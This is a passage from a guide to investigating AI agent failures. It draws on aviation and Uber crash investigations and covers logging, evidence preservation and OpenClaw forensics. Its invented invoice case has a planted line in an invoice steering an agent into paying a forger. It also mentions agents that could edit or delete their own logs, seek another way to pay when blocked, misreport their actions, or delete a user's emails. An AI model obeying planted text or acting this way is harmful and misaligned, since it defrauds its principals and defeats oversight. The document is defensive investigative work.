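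The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 585, Boeing 737-291, N999UA, Uncontrolled Collision With Terrain* (1992) left two explanations open, one of which was a fault in the flight controls. Crews had reported unexplained swings to the right on two flights in the week before the crash, and the wreckage contained several defects in the rudder system. But the board calculated that the pilots could easily have countered any rudder movement these defects might cause. A pilot's ground check in July 1992 also showed that the rudder of some 737s could move the wrong way, but the board examined the rudder valve from flight 585 and concluded that it could not have failed like that.

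The other explanation was a rotor, a horizontal whirl of air that strong winds can form near mountains. Such winds were blowing, and one witness had seen rotor clouds. But in simulations, a rotor caused extreme difficulty only if it spun about ten times as fast as a typical one that day. Flying through its core should also have made the recorded altitude jump by several hundred feet, but the recording contained no such jump.

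The board considered a rotor more likely than a rudder fault, but said it could not explain the missing jump and "could not identify conclusive evidence" for any cause. It also said that a recording of the positions of the rudder and of the panels that control roll would have helped. Investigators could have used those positions to calculate how the aircraft should have moved and compared this with how it did move. A difference would have pointed to an outside force such as a rotor.

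The aircraft did not record these parameters because its design was old. From 1970, US rules required newly certified types of airliner to record 17 parameters, but manufacturers could keep building older types, including the 737, with simpler recorders. In 1987 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gave airlines until 1994 to record at least 11 parameters. The airlines' trade association then asked for an exemption, arguing that its members would soon retire many of the aircraft.

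### USAir 427: a known movement with an unknown origin

On 8 September 1994 another 737, USAir flight 427, rolled to the left and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people aboard. Its recorder stored 13 parameters, according to the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* (1999). (Many accounts give 11, the number the rules were about to require.) The 13 parameters included bank, pitch and the position of the control column, but not of the rudder or its pedals.

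Because the bank angle was available, investigators could work out that the rudder had swung rapidly to the left, as far as the airflow allowed, but the data did not show what had moved it. A pilot might have pressed the left pedal and held it down for over 20 seconds, until impact, or the rudder might have moved against the pilots' commands.

The aircraft had met the wake of a Boeing 727 flying ahead of it, so the board also had to consider the wake's role in the accident. In 1995, test pilots flew a 737 into such wakes about 150 times. The effects usually lasted a few seconds and never caused a loss of control. Specialists also studied the pilots' speech and breathing on the voice recording, which was of excellent quality. The board judged that this and other evidence about the crew's behaviour did not fit a pilot holding down the wrong pedal.

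Laboratory tests revealed a possible mechanism. A valve with one sliding part inside another directs hydraulic fluid to the 737's rudder. Under an extreme temperature difference, the outer slide could jam against its housing. If a pilot then pressed a pedal hard, the inner slide could travel too far and send the fluid the wrong way, moving the rudder opposite to the command. Such a jam could leave no mark, so an unmarked valve in the wreckage was no evidence against a jam. However, airliners do not normally meet such temperature differences, and the board never established how the jam could occur in ordinary service.

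### Eastwind 517: the crew who could be asked

On 9 June 1996, Eastwind Airlines flight 517 swung and rolled to the right near Richmond, Virginia. The pilots regained control and landed, with all 53 people aboard unhurt. The data recorder stored 11 parameters, but again none for the rudder. The voice recorder kept only about the last 30 minutes and continued to run after the upset, so it recorded over the event. This time, however, investigators could examine an intact aircraft and interview both pilots.

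The captain told investigators that he had immediately "stood pretty hard" on the left pedal, which felt stiffer than normal, and that the aircraft did not respond properly. The first officer also remembered seeing him press the pedal hard. Their figures were less reliable. The captain first estimated the bank at 25 to 30 degrees, but the recorder showed 10 to 15, and his estimate of how far the pedal had moved fell from three or four inches to one or two in a later interview.

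Boeing proposed another explanation. The yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections, might have pushed the rudder to the right, and the pilots might have responded by pressing the right pedal when it stopped pushing. This was a serious alternative because investigators had found damaged wiring and a wrongly adjusted yaw damper on the aircraft. However, it matched the recorded heading only if the pilots had reacted within a fraction of a second. In a later test flight, the captain took three-fifths of a second to react, even though he knew what was coming.

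For Boeing's account to be right, the pilots must also have held about 6 degrees of right rudder for ten seconds or more. With a working rudder, that takes only moderate pressure and an inch of movement on the right pedal, so the captain would have had to misremember it as standing on the left pedal. A full push on a working right pedal would have given about 9 degrees, which did not match the recording either. A reversed rudder fitted both the data and the testimony. The testimony supplied the direction and rough force of the captain's push, which the recorder had not stored.

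### The revised finding

In March 1999 the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' commands on all three flights. Two years later it replaced its first report on the Colorado Springs crash with *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001), which gives the same probable cause.

| | United 585 | USAir 427 | Eastwind 517 |
|---|---|---|---|
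| Parameters | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Bank angle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rudder position and pedal force | No | No | No |
| Voice recording of the upset | Yes | Yes | Overwritten |
| Evidence that later changed or settled the conclusion | New valve tests, simulations, study of the pilots' voices, wind measurements, the other two cases | Wake flights, simulations, valve tests, study of the pilots' voices | Pilots' testimony, simulations, test flight |

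The board had no new recording from flight 585, but it had learned of a way for the rudder to reverse that it did not know about in 1992, and it had run new simulations on the old data. Weather researchers had also measured rotors around Colorado Springs in 1997. The strongest turned at 0.05 radians a second, and a rotor would need to turn at about 0.6 to cause extreme difficulty. High-altitude winds were two to three times stronger on the day of the crash than during the study, but a rotor three times as strong would still have reached only a quarter of the necessary speed. The board now called a rotor "very unlikely".

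The finding on flight 585 is still the weakest of the three. The plane's valve was too badly damaged for investigators to measure the internal clearances accurately, and its recorder held the least data. Much of the case rests on the flight's resemblance to the other two. Boeing also objected to the reasoning on flight 427, arguing in a submission excerpted in AVweb's *USAir 427* that a theoretical explanation can become a probable cause only when there is conclusive evidence for it.

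In June 1997 the FAA ordered airlines to fit redesigned valves within two years, although it wrote in 1998 that it had no evidence that a reversal had ever happened, in service or in testing. Regulators can reasonably order a repair on weaker evidence than investigators need to establish a cause, particularly when the suspected fault could kill everyone aboard. Flight International reported that the US fleet had the new valves by the time of the revised finding.

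### Jeju Air 2216: the record stopped with the power

A recorder that captures more parameters is little help if it stops during the emergency. On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, struck birds as it approached Muan in South Korea. It landed on its belly, ran off the runway and hit a mound supporting an antenna that guides aircraft to the runway. Of the 181 people aboard, 179 died. South Korea's accident investigation board announced in January 2025 that both recorders had stopped at 8:58:50, seconds before the pilots declared an emergency and about four minutes before impact.

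The missing minutes cover most of what the crew did after the bird strike. Investigators have tried to fill the gap with physical evidence. In July 2025 they told victims' families that the crew had shut down the left engine although the right one was more badly damaged. The families objected that this blamed the pilots too early. An engine and a switch in the wreckage can indicate which engine was off, but without a voice recording investigators cannot establish whether the crew chose the wrong engine by mistake or shut it down for a reason.

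A loss of electrical power most likely caused the gap, which would mean that the failure under investigation also stopped the recording. Since 2010, US rules have required new airliners to have a ten-minute backup power supply for the voice recorder, but this aircraft was built in 2009. An AI system can lose evidence in the same way if the harness that writes the log crashes, because the record then stops at the point an investigator most needs to see.

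Investigators can study other questions without the recorders by examining the mound and the documents about its construction, and much of the later inquiry has concerned this evidence. In August 2026, police sought indictments of seven transport ministry officials, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). The officials may have given false information about the localizer, according to Cardoso's *Coreia denuncia sete funcionários por acidente com avião da Jeju Air* (2026).

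이 (2026) reported in October, in *제주항공 참사 로컬라이저 둔덕 재수색 완료...기체 잔해 62.1㎏ 수습*, that a renewed search of the mound had recovered another 62.1 kilograms of wreckage, almost 22 months after the crash. Long investigations are common in aviation. Half of international accident investigations have no final report, according to Ryan (2026) in *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*.

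### Uber in Tempe: a record of the software's decisions

Investigators of a 2018 road accident had the kind of data the 737 cases lacked. On the night of 18 March, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had stored what its sensors detected, how it classified each object and the path it predicted for each one. The NTSB could therefore describe the software's behaviour to a fraction of a second in its 2019 report on the collision.

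| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Partly in the SUV's path, so the software plans to steer around it |
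| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path, so the software begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software starts to slow the SUV and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. The software also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking, and they relied on the human operator to act during it.

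An inward-facing camera filmed the operator looking at her phone, then back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The division had no safety manager, had cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one, and disabled Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

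A detailed log was enough to establish what the software did, but the board needed interviews and company documents to explain why one distracted person was the last safeguard. An investigator using the same timings could also have named the software's design as the probable cause.

### What the industries built

In response to the 737 cases, the FAA ruled in 1997 that airliners built after August 2002 must record 88 parameters, including the pilots' control forces. Older aircraft had to record far fewer, and the NTSB objected that existing 737s would still not record how hard a pilot pressed the pedals. It wrote that this data would have resolved all three investigations sooner. Airlines also had years to comply. A Metrojet 737 that had an upset in February 1999 was due for heavy maintenance the next month, but was not scheduled to get its new recorder until 2001.

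Regulators also require a recorder's memory to sit in an armoured case that can withstand impact, fire and deep water. The recorder on flight 427 was damaged inside and out, but its memory module was intact and gave good data. A 2024 US law requires airliners to keep 25 hours of cockpit sound, to prevent the loss of recordings like Eastwind's.

Cars have event data recorders, which typically save a few seconds of speed, braking and seat-belt data around a crash. The European Union has required them in all new cars since July 2024. The US does not require them but sets a standard for those that manufacturers install. These recorders suit cars driven by a person who can be questioned about their decisions. In Tempe, where software was driving, a basic recorder would have shown that the SUV barely slowed, but not that the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian.

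In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent of the flight recorder for robots, which would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public would be unlikely to trust robots without one. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft standard for ethical black boxes in social robots. The standard remains a proposal, whereas aviation authorities can ground an aircraft that lacks its recorder.

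### How far the comparison holds

AI investigators have a great advantage over air crash investigators because they can copy the software that failed and run it again. Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe through a revised version of its software, which by the company's account recognised a pedestrian about four and a half seconds before the original impact. For the forged invoice, an investigator with the right model and the saved input could repeat the payment decision a thousand times for less than the cost of one test flight.

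Copies of a model are also identical, while Boeing's supplier finished each rudder valve by hand, so no two were quite alike. If two companies used the same version of a model with the same settings, evidence from one company's agent can therefore apply to the other's more directly than evidence from Eastwind's valve applied to United's.

Even without nondeterminism, a rerun that doesn't fail proves little if it doesn't recreate the condition that triggered the failure. In 1984 a 737 rudder unit malfunctioned in flight, passed its tests on the ground, was installed in a second aircraft and malfunctioned again. The tests had not recreated whatever condition set off the fault. With an AI agent, that condition might be a long inbox or a document that has since changed.

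Aviation has no close parallel to an agent that can edit its own record. A pilot may be able to cut the power to a flight recorder but cannot change the altitudes stored in it. If the harness keeps its transcripts in a folder the agent can reach, the agent could alter or delete them. It might do this without any intent to deceive, for example by deleting old logs when told to free up disk space. The record also includes the agent's own statements, such as a message that it has cleared all the invoices, which are more like a pilot's remarks on the voice recorder than a measurement of the rudder's position.

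The Tempe log was also unusually easy to read because Uber's engineers had given the software explicit categories, such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and it recorded which one it was using. A language model has no labelled variable for "this instruction came from a fraudster", so its harness can save every input and output without recording the judgement that led from one to the other.

The largest difference is that aircraft obey physical laws. The NTSB could calculate the rudder's position from a few numbers from flight 427, because only certain rudder movements would turn an aircraft of that weight and speed in that way. Investigators cannot calculate the text in the model's context from a payment of 40,000 euros, because the planted line and the missing rule could each produce the same transfer to the same account, though not necessarily on every run. If nobody saved the input to step 6,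 investigators can only guess at it and test their guesses.

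## Choose what an AI system must record

A company has to choose what its agent records before it knows what will go wrong. Recording everything is expensive, but investigators usually can't recover what wasn't saved at the time. The company can start by listing the questions an investigation may have to answer, then keep the records that could help answer them.

Ezell and colleagues sort useful records into three categories. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as a filter in the harness. System documentation and access show how the developer built and changed the system, and let investigators run it again. Tool information covers what the agent's tools could do, what they did and what state they were in. The specification below uses these categories and adds human approvals and the position of random-number streams, neither of which is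 in the paper's table.

| Record | Category | Question it answers | What nobody can decide without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact input to each model call, after the harness has trimmed or summarised it | Activity log | What information did the model have when it acted? | Whether the model broke the payment rule or never received it |
| Raw outputs and reasoning traces | Activity log | What did the model propose, and what did it write beforehand? | Whether the model asked for the wrong payment or the harness garbled a correct request |
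| Tool calls with full results | Activity log, tool information | What did the agent do, and what came back? | Whether the invoice the agent opened contained the planted line |
| Timestamps and run identifiers | Activity log | In what order did things happen? | Whether the rule dropped out before or after the payment |
| Permissions and approvals | Tool information | What could the agent do, and who had agreed to it? | Whether the agent exceeded its authority or used authority that someone had given it |
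| State of the environment before and after the run | Tool information | What did the agent find, and what did it change? | Whether the account was missing from the supplier register that day or disappeared later |
| Exact model and harness versions | System documentation | Which system failed? | Whether a rerun tests the system that failed or its successor |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | System documentation | How did the software choose among likely tokens? | Whether a failure rate measured in reruns applies to the original run |
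| Position of each random-number stream | System documentation | Which random draws came next? | Whether a rerun went differently because of the change under test or because of new draws |
| Change logs | System documentation | What had changed since the system last worked? | Whether the failure began with an update |

The first thing the system must record is the text the harness sent, which can differ from the conversation the user sees. If the provider adds to the input or encrypts part of it, as with Codex, the company can save only its own side of the exchange. It then needs to agree with the provider, before any incident, on how investigators can obtain the rest.

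To resume a run partway through, an investigator needs both the seed, which is the starting value that determines a program's sequence of random numbers, and the run's position in that sequence. If a run had used 4,000 numbers by step 6, restarting from the seed at that point would give the first number instead of the 4,001st. A customer of a commercial model usually can't record the position for the model's sampling, which happens on the provider's servers, but can record it for any part of the harness or test environment that makes its own random choices.

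The state of the environment is easy to overlook because much of it lies outside the conversation. Ezell and colleagues say, for example, that developers should record the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent uses it. They also note that browser snapshots may not show whether the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session. For the invoice agent, the company would need a copy of the supplier register as it stood on that Thursday.

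### Which records separate the three suspects

The agent's outputs alone would fit all three suspects. The input to step 6 is much more informative, because an investigator can check it for both the planted line (suspect A) and the payment rule (suspect B).

| Planted line in the input? | Payment rule in the input? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The missing rule remains a suspect, and the line could have acted only through an earlier step |
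| Yes | No | Both remain suspects |
| Yes | Yes | The rule was not missing, so only the line remains |
| No | Yes | The rule was not missing, and the line could have acted only through an earlier step, which leaves the ambiguous request or a mistake by the model |

The company should save the input to every call, not just the one before the payment. If the harness had summarised the conversation after the agent opened the invoice, the summary might have included the claim that the account needed no check but left out the planted line.

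In the invented case both faults were present, so investigators cannot tell from the saved input alone which of them mattered. The input does show which conditions they need to recreate, and the versions, sampling settings and tool results let them do so. The harness's change log can show whether a recent update made the payment rule removable.

Suspect C, the ambiguous request, requires other evidence. The reasoning trace from step 3 may show whether the model considered both meanings of "clear". Investigators still have to interview the employee, preferably before the employee learns which answer the company would prefer.

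### What missing inputs cost

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder a failure is to trace when part of the record is missing. They collected 220 failed runs from two systems that divide work among several agents and one single-agent programming system. A small program placed between each system and its model saved every request and response. Experts then labelled the component responsible for each failure and the step at which failure became inevitable. Their first, independent labels agreed only moderately well, scoring 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

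The researchers next had language models look for the same component and step, with different parts of the record removed. These are the results for their best method that worked from the record alone, in which a model could search the record and look up entries as it needed them:

| Record available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its configuration | 57% | 23% |
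| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs reduced accuracy more than removing the description of the system, and the reduction was greater for finding the step than for finding the component. Chen and colleagues report the difference between 17% and 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but even with the full record the method chose the wrong step in 70% of cases. The method could also compare against the correct answer to each task, and without that answer its accuracy fell to 26%. Letting it rerun the system from the steps it suspected raised accuracy from 30% to 33%.

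These percentages describe automated methods and models from 2025. Newer models may find more in the same logs, but no model can recover information that nobody saved. The same researchers examined 184 failures in an older collection, Who&When, which contains agents' outputs but not their inputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these cases a developer could not reliably identify the source of the failure. Some logs included snippets of the agents' reasoning, but the snippets did not show what information each agent had received.

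The start of a run is especially important to record. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, failures were concentrated in the early steps, yet the method identified only 8% of the failure steps in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later. A harness that saves disk space by keeping only the end of each long run would therefore discard the part investigators find hardest to reconstruct.

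### When a log exists but does not answer the question

A company may also have plenty of logs and wrongly assume they are sufficient. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested simple versions of this assumption by degrading evidence on purpose. The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases covering eight kinds of record, including workflow graphs, signed chains of delegated authority and logs of blocked tool calls. For each case it asks whether the record establishes eight properties of a decision:

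- who acted
- on whose authority
- what the action was
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
- which data or resources it touched
- which versions were in use
- how strongly the evidence has been verified

One eighth of the cases are complete. In the others, the benchmark removes the policy, the version information or the evidence of authority, includes conflicting records of who acted, or breaks links between entries. Of the two harshest conditions, one leaves only the final action and the other leaves only paperwork written afterwards.

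Solozobov then tested several simple rules for judging whether each record was sufficient. Two of them, one accepting any record that contained a trace of the decision and the other any record in a valid format, were each wrong in 75% of cases because they approved records that lacked something necessary. A rule that looked for a signed or chained ledger entry was wrong in 50%. Two stricter rules, one requiring four types of document and the other running a validity check specific to the kind of record, never approved an insufficient record. Neither did Solozobov's own scoring program, which checked each property separately, but it was right about only 56% of the individual properties. Its accuracy was lowest, at 25%, when the records conflicted about who had acted.

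The 75% means that six of the eight conditions left a trace in place while making the record insufficient, since a rule was wrong either in all eight cases of a condition or in none. It does not estimate how often real logs are inadequate. The "correct" answers come from rules written for the benchmark, and Solozobov acknowledges that they do not show how common such gaps are in practice.

The procedure is still useful as a drill. A company can take the complete record of a harmless run, delete one item at a time, and see which questions its staff can no longer answer. If the invoice company deleted the model inputs, it would still have a well-formed, time-stamped log of every payment. Before any fraud occurred, its staff would learn that this log could not show whether the payment rule had been in force.

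### Recording the agent's reasons

The logs described so far record an agent's reasons only as loose text, if at all. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes storing them in the fixed fields of an "Agent Execution Record". At each step the agent fills in its intent (why it chose the action), its observation (what it concluded from the result) and its inference (how this changes its strategy). The record also holds each version of the agent's plan, with the reason for every revision, and a final verdict that lists the steps supporting it.

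Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent diagnosing a database failure. It first checks whether network names resolve correctly, stating that its aim is to rule out a network fault. They do, so it checks the program that accepts connections on each server. It finds that the program is not running on one server and revises its plan to examine that server. Another agent might make the same second check for a different reason, such as an error code it recognised. The tool calls would be identical, so Vispute and Kadam want agents to record their reasons at the time.

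Such a record is direct evidence of what the agent wrote, but only indirect evidence of what caused its action. Vispute and Kadam warn that an agent may construct a coherent story afterwards, or fill the fields with plausible but empty text. If the intent field for the forged payment read, "Account check not required, according to the invoice," that would show that the model had taken in the planted line and would be a good reason to test suspect A first. But if the rule was missing, the model might have paid anyway and mentioned the line only because it was there. A rerun without the line could test this. If the field did not mention the line, suspect A would still be possible, since a model can be influenced by text it does not cite.

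Asking for reasons may also change the agent's behaviour. Vispute and Kadam say that structured reasons often improve its responses. Investigators who add these fields after an incident, to learn more from a rerun, are therefore changing the conditions they want to reproduce.

The agent's account of its actions is easier to check than its account of its reasons. In the proposed design, three separate programs record the messages sent to tools, the commands run and the files changed, in a log the agent can read but not alter. A script then compares this log with the agent's own record and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. This comparison could catch an agent that reports searching in the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn. The paper describes a plan to evaluate the system but gives no results yet. The steps in its example omit the model's full input, so a record in that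 form would not show whether the payment rule was missing.

### Costs and cheaper alternatives

Storage grows quickly because a harness normally resends the whole conversation with every model call. Suppose a run has 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens. The last input is 100,000 tokens long, but a log that stores every input in full contains 5.05 million tokens. At about four bytes per token, the log takes up 20 megabytes to record 0.4 megabytes of new text. A company can avoid most of this duplication by storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces went into each input, in what order. The harness then has to log every deletion and summary exactly, or investigators will reconstruct an input the model never received.

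Privacy is harder to protect, because the most useful records contain customers' emails, names and account numbers. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete logs for investigators who request them. Trade secrets raise a similar problem, since system prompts, harness code and training records show competitors how a product works. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators examine the system on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection. This better protects the developer's secrets, but outsiders have to trust findings they cannot check.

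The logs are also a security risk. They can contain passwords and access keys that users gave the agent, so the harness should remove these before saving the logs. The planted line also remains dangerous, because any language model that investigators use to analyze the transcript will read an instruction written to manipulate the agent.

Each way of reducing these costs removes something an investigator might need.

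| Option | What the company gains | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Record a random sample of runs | Less storage and less personal data | Most rare failures: at 5%, the run that paid the forger has a 1 in 20 chance of being in the log |
| Keep only runs that ended in an error or alarm | Much less storage | Failures that looked like successes, and normal runs for comparison |
| Delete full records after a set period and keep a summary (tiered retention) | Less long-term storage | Failures that nobody notices in time |
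| Keep the content in sealed storage, with separate permission to open it | Fewer people can read sensitive text | Time, or the whole record if the key is lost |
| Remove or replace personal details | Better privacy | The detail that triggered the failure, if it was among those removed |
| Keep only a fingerprint of each text, a short code computed from it | Almost no storage or readable data | The text itself, since the fingerprint can only confirm a copy found elsewhere |

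Sampling works for estimating how often an agent does something common, but poorly for explaining one particular loss. Tiered retention helps only if someone notices the failure before the full logs are deleted. If the genuine supplier allows 30 days for payment and complains on day 31, a company that keeps full logs for 30 days has just deleted the evidence. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept records for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, but a payment that looks normal would not trigger that extension.

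Default retention periods can be much shorter. Vispute and Kadam's software keeps up to 50 records, each for up to 14 days, unless someone marks a record for preservation. An agent that handles 200 cases a day would reach the 50-record limit in six hours.

Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents that make financial decisions or use people's accounts, even when no incident has occurred. For every run that uses the payment tool, the invoice company could reasonably keep the full record in sealed storage until several months after a supplier would notice a missing payment. The company could keep records of only a sample of the runs in which the agent just reads documents.

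### What the technical standards ask for

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for reporting its own activity. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span is the record of one operation, such as a model call. The conventions recommend recording the temperature, the number of tokens and the name of the model that responded, which may differ from the one the harness requested. They also include the seed if the request contained one, but describe the same seed only as making the same result "more likely".

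By default, however, software that follows the conventions should not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because these are often large and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. If the invoice company had kept the defaults, its log could show when the agent called the payment tool, but not which account received the money. A sudden drop in input tokens might show that the harness had shortened the conversation, but not that it had removed the payment rule.

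Developers can switch on full recording. For production systems where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry's conventions also let software shorten recorded messages, so developers need to check that their log contains the complete input. Developers should also expect the conventions to change. They moved to their own repository in June 2026 and still had no official release on 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

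The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a more general standard, ISO/IEC 24970. According to the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and logging can slow the system down. The draft lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. The list does not include shortening a model's input.

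The German technical association VDE summarises the required contents in its *EU AI Act* (2025). They include error codes, severity, failed operations, recovery attempts and, where privacy permits, user identities. Most of these items suit a program that reports its own faults. But the forged payment might have produced no error, since the model requested it, the tool accepted it and the bank carried it out. The draft also leaves the log format open, so two systems could both follow it but keep quite different evidence.

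A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to help companies meet the logging requirement in the EU's AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027 (*prEN 18229-1*).

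## Preserve the evidence and check that it is genuine

A company that logged everything can still lose its evidence in the first hours after an incident, often because its own staff restart or update the system. OpenClaw, the assistant that began deleting Summer Yue's emails, keeps its runtime logs in a temporary folder. Gruber and Hilgert found in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) that it deletes any log file more than 24 hours old whenever it starts up. Changing the log settings triggers the same deletion. Someone who restarts the assistant a few days after an incident to check whether it now works properly would erase the log from the day of the incident.

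### The first hours

Digital investigators copy evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Suppose an employee at the invoice company notices the 40,000-euro transfer on Thursday afternoon, while the agent is still running. A sensible order of work would be:

| Step | In the invoice case | What would destroy the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm from outside the agent | Ask the bank to recall the transfer and to refuse further payments from the agent | Shutting the machine down to achieve the same thing |
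| Capture the running state | Pause the machine and save its memory and disk | A restart |
| Copy short-lived files | Save temporary logs and lists of delegated tasks | Automatic clean-up, sometimes within an hour |
| Freeze the versions | Switch off updates and save the harness code, its settings and the exact model name | An update, or the provider's withdrawal of the model |
| Write to suppliers | Ask the model provider, email host and bank to hold their records | The suppliers' own deletion schedules |

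The hardest decision is whether to shut the agent down at once. Cutting the power prevents further payments but wipes the machine's memory, which may hold tool results the harness had not yet saved, actions waiting for approval, and the text assembled for the latest model call. OpenClaw does not store this text on disk, so memory might contain the only local copy of what the model received. An investigator needs that copy to check suspect B, the missing payment rule. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine memory, so it is unclear how often an investigator could recover the text. If the agent is left running, it overwrites its memory as it works and may pay someone else.

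A company can often avoid the choice by having the bank block the agent's payments and then pausing the agent. Pausing is easiest if the agent runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire state an administrator can save to a file. The pause should follow within minutes, because the agent is still working on its task and, when its payment calls fail, may look for another way to pay or change files to try to fix the fault. Staff should also pause an agent that looks idle, because some agents, including OpenClaw, start scheduled tasks without a new request. If the agent is destroying data on the machine and nobody can pause it, staff should cut the power and accept losing the contents of the machine's memory.

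A letter to a supplier should ask it to preserve the records immediately, since deciding who may see them can take weeks. The letter should identify the account, the model calls and their times, including the time zone. The model provider is the most important supplier to contact, because it may have the full input, including any text its own servers added. If the company has an agreement under which the provider stores nothing, the provider may have no records to preserve.

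From the first step, someone should keep a chain of custody, which is a log of who handled each piece of evidence, when, and why. Investigators store the first copy untouched and work on duplicates. The log should also list what staff changed while stopping the harm. Otherwise, a later investigator could mistake the failed payment calls that followed the block for part of the original fault.

### OpenClaw as a worked case

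Gruber and Hilgert studied what an investigator could recover from the disk of a computer running the assistant OpenClaw. They first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data, then installed it on a Linux virtual machine. They saved a complete image of the disk, performed one action, such as sending a voice message or adding a calendar event, and saved another image. A program compared each pair of images and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and checked them against the actions they had performed.

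Because they knew what had happened, they could work out which file recorded each action. An investigator who finds the same files after a real incident can use them to infer what actions were taken. A company could run the same exercise on its own harness before an incident occurs.

Nearly all the evidence was in one hidden folder. Gruber and Hilgert sort it into five "planes", meant as a checklist for other agents too:

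| Plane | What it can tell an investigator | Main sources in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the model arrived at an action | Reasoning traces in the session transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | `openclaw.json`, its backups, and files describing the agent's persona and limits |
| Knowledge and recall | What information it had accumulated | `MEMORY.md`, `USER.md`, daily notes and a search database |
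| Communication and input/output | Who exchanged what with it | Messages in the transcripts, channel settings, files users sent |
| Actions and effects | What it did | Tool calls and results in the transcripts, records of scheduled and delegated tasks |

The session transcripts are the richest source of evidence. Each tool call has an identifier that reappears on its result, so an investigator can match the two. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, which stays on the disk. Dated backups of the settings let investigators estimate which permissions were in force at a given time. But by default, OpenClaw removes each entry in the list of delegated tasks about 60 minutes after creating it, and under some settings it removes the entry as soon as the task ends.

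Gruber and Hilgert tested the five planes on published studies of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents, and of the ChatGPT mobile app. All the AI-related evidence fitted. This is a weak test, since almost anything would fit categories this broad, but it was useful for showing gaps in the evidence. The AutoGen study had recovered nothing on reasoning or actions, partly because its researchers had not treated reasoning traces as evidence to look for.

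#### Linking an act to a request

An investigator also has to establish whether the user asked for what the agent did. Gruber and Hilgert propose tracing each action backwards through the transcript, to see whether the reasoning before it cites a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled task or the model's own earlier conclusions. The investigator then classifies the action as one of the following:

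- **directly instructed:** the user asked for it
- **interpretively derived:** the user's request was ambiguous, and the agent acted on one reading of it
- **autonomously initiated:** the agent did it without a request
- **indeterminate:** the evidence does not settle the matter

A transcript can mislabel who wrote a message. When OpenClaw delegates work to a subagent (a temporary helper), the subagent's transcript may attribute the instructions to a "user" although the main agent wrote them. A transcript can also contain more than the person saw. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer, without the reasoning or tool calls, so an investigator who reads the whole transcript could overestimate the user's chance of noticing a problem.

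In the invoice case, the ten genuine payments were "directly instructed" if the employee's "clear" plainly meant "pay", and "interpretively derived" if it was ambiguous. If the planted line caused the model to skip the account check, a fraudster partly caused the forged payment, and the scale has no category for instructions from a third party. Calling that payment "autonomously initiated" would hide the attack. Investigators should add a category for such instructions and choose a standard of proof, which the scale does not set.

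#### What the disk could not show

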